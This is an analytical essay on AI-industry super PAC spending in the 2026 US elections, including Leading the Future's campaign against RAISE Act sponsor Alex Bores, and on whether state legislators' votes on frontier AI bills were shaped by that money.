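Most of the campaign money in AI politics passes through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates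 raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit told CNBC that it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. That includes $20 million from Anthropic, which the nonprofit may use to educate the public but not to influence elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

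Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the midterms. That figure covers donors on both sides. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

By July 2026, Leading the Future had spent about twice as much supporting candidates in federal races ($16.5 million) as opposing them (about $8 million), according to the tracker run by Citation Needed. Almost all of the opposition spending targeted one candidate.

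### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him. CNBC attributes the spending largely to his push for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed, and notes that the group supports the final law. The stricter bill is at 4 on the illustrative scale, and the final law is a little above 2.

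Estimates of the money supporting him range from $13 million to $19 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the lowest figure, which counts only Public First's network. City & State (2026) gives $18 million, which includes money from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. Sledge calculates that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on all of that year's primaries, 42% of it on Bores.

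Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who led 39% to 35% with 85% of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

There is only weak evidence that Bores lost his race for Congress because he sponsored a frontier bill. AI groups spent at least $5 million more for him than against him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, adds that Lasher was expected to win anyway and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. With that money added to Leading the Future's spending, the totals for the two sides are about equal.

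The attack may even have helped him. Nathan Calvin works for Encode AI, the advocacy group, then called Encode Justice, that helped sponsor SB 1047. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is on Bores's side, and a candidate can rise in a crowded primary for many reasons. But Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, which is odd given that it had just spent $8 million to get it.

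Lasher's win also makes it harder to argue that voters rejected AI rules, because he had cosponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and supported halting new data centres. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

So legislators faced visible political consequences for leading the campaign for the bill, but not for voting for it. In New York, 177 legislators voted for the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Leading the Future spent heavily against one of them. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had opposed California's frontier bills, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores, while still running, similarly warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying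 to regulate AI. If he was right, the effect would be hard to see, because it would consist of bills that lawmakers never introduced.

### The votes came before the money

Legislators who voted on SB 1047 in 2024 or the RAISE Act in June 2025 could not have feared an attack from Leading the Future, which didn't exist yet. California's final votes on SB 53 came about a month after the group launched. By the time Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in May 2026, the group was well into its campaign against Bores, but OpenAI had testified for the bill, so a yes vote carried little risk of offending OpenAI's president.

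Earlier votes carried other risks. Members could lose donors or the favour of their leaders, as Jasmeet Bains had over Newsom's bill on oil profits. On SB 1047, though, party pressure on Democrats was mostly to vote yes, so voting no was riskier for them.

Bores wasn't knowingly making a sacrifice when he sponsored the bill in 2025 either. His later conduct is somewhat better evidence, because he kept AI regulation at the centre of his campaign while the advertisements ran. But by then the issue was also bringing him more money than it cost him.

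Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, is a stronger case. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his June contest for a state Senate seat, according to Axios. No other legislator in this account has taken a risk with their party for AI rules quite as openly, except perhaps the Republican senators who fought the federal ban.

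### Scott Wiener's race

Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which was stricter than the RAISE Act, and then ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. He won in November 2026, beating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but she may have preferred Chan for other reasons. Wiener's win suggests that frontier bills do not reliably bring punishment, since he should have been a prime target if they did.

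Wiener also had far more money behind him. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, count at least $18 million spent for him and $5 million for Chan. Only part of his support came from people interested in AI. The Information reported that Public First gave money to help him, and Mission Local found that Anthropic employees and OpenAI employees, as groups, had each given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of his campaign. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, so they and the company's staff evidently disagreed.

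In the San Francisco race, a rival of Wiener's instead thought it worth attacking him for regulating AI too little. Saikat Chakrabarti accused him of meeting AI lobbyists and then watering down his bill until it was "practically meaningless", New India Abroad reported. The accusation had some basis, since SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but Newsom's veto explains the change better than lobbyists' money does.

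Leading the Future may have targeted Bores and not Wiener because Bores looked easier to beat. A group that wants to frighten other politicians needs its target to lose, and Wiener was a well-known state senator with a head start. He had also negotiated SB 53 with the governor's office, which may have made him look acceptable to the industry.

A third author of a state AI bill, the Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel, also won a House seat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican he unseated, and a super PAC funded by Larsen had spent $977,000 supporting him in the primary. Two wins and a close loss are too few to prove that writing an AI bill helps a legislator's career, but they don't suggest that it ends one.

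### What the elections say about AI rules

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. That record is less impressive given that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win, as Kovacevich points out. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost.

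The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who chose a candidate on that basis weren't expressing a view about frontier developers, but the candidate knows who paid for the advertisement.

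### The missing statistical study

Nobody appears to have published a statistical study relating legislators' votes on the frontier bills to their party, district, donations or contact with lobbyists. The votes could support only a simple one. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor in the model. In California's Assembly, 31 members did not vote aye on SB 1047, which is enough for about three factors. The votes in New York's Senate and Illinois's House were too lopsided to analyse.

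Party alone accounts for much of the California record. If we guess that every Democrat votes aye and no Republican does, we are right about 61 of 79 Assembly members on SB 1047 (77%) and 71 of 80 on SB 53 (89%). Donations and district could help explain the votes of the other 18 and 9 members. But a link between donations and votes would be hard to interpret, because donors like to give to people who already agree with them.

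The closest published work, *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, covers AI bills in general across all fifty states since 2018. It divides them into consumer protection and economic development, then uses roll calls to test whether legislators' ideology and party are related to their support for each kind. The design is suitable, but frontier bills fit its categories badly. Preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon isn't consumer protection in the ordinary sense, and legislators may divide over it differently.

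In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Purdue University researcher Daniel Schiff examines whether AI policy is becoming more partisan, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. His sample is under 2% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most. The survey also records only what legislators say, so it would be very useful to match their answers to their later votes.

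Another approach is to look at which bills pass. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* tracked 386 bills up to October 2025. Bills to protect individuals made up the largest share of those still active but had the lowest passage rate. That fits with legislators promising more protection than they deliver, but it could equally mean that such bills are harder to draft or committee chairs held them back.

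### Do votes or words go further?

Legislators may be voting for stricter rules than they talk about because rules are popular. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner (*Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*) that public support probably explains much of legislators' interest in such bills, though his group supported SB 315, which gives him an obvious reason to think so.

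Voters can't reward lawmakers for votes they never hear about. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, even though it had risen faster than any other. That level of public concern seems enough to make voting no slightly uncomfortable, but not enough to make a member fight for a bill. This fits the New York Senate's vote on the RAISE Act well.

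The other reading is that legislators are stricter in their words than in their votes because they risk nothing by issuing warnings. Several members of Congress have called for strong federal rules, but none has voted for one because their leaders have never scheduled such a vote. Only Sanders, who could try to force one, is open to much criticism for not backing his words with a vote.

Both readings may be right, but about different people. Most state legislators do seem to have voted for more restraint than they have called for in public, mainly because they risked so little by voting yes. The few members of Congress who often speak about AI have called for much more restraint than they have voted for, and it isn't yet clear whether they would vote for it.

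A vote in the new Congress would be more informative than any of the state votes if Leading the Future opposed the bill. Members would know what happened to Bores, and that the group finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against him. Some might decide from his narrow loss and Wiener's win that the threat isn't very frightening.
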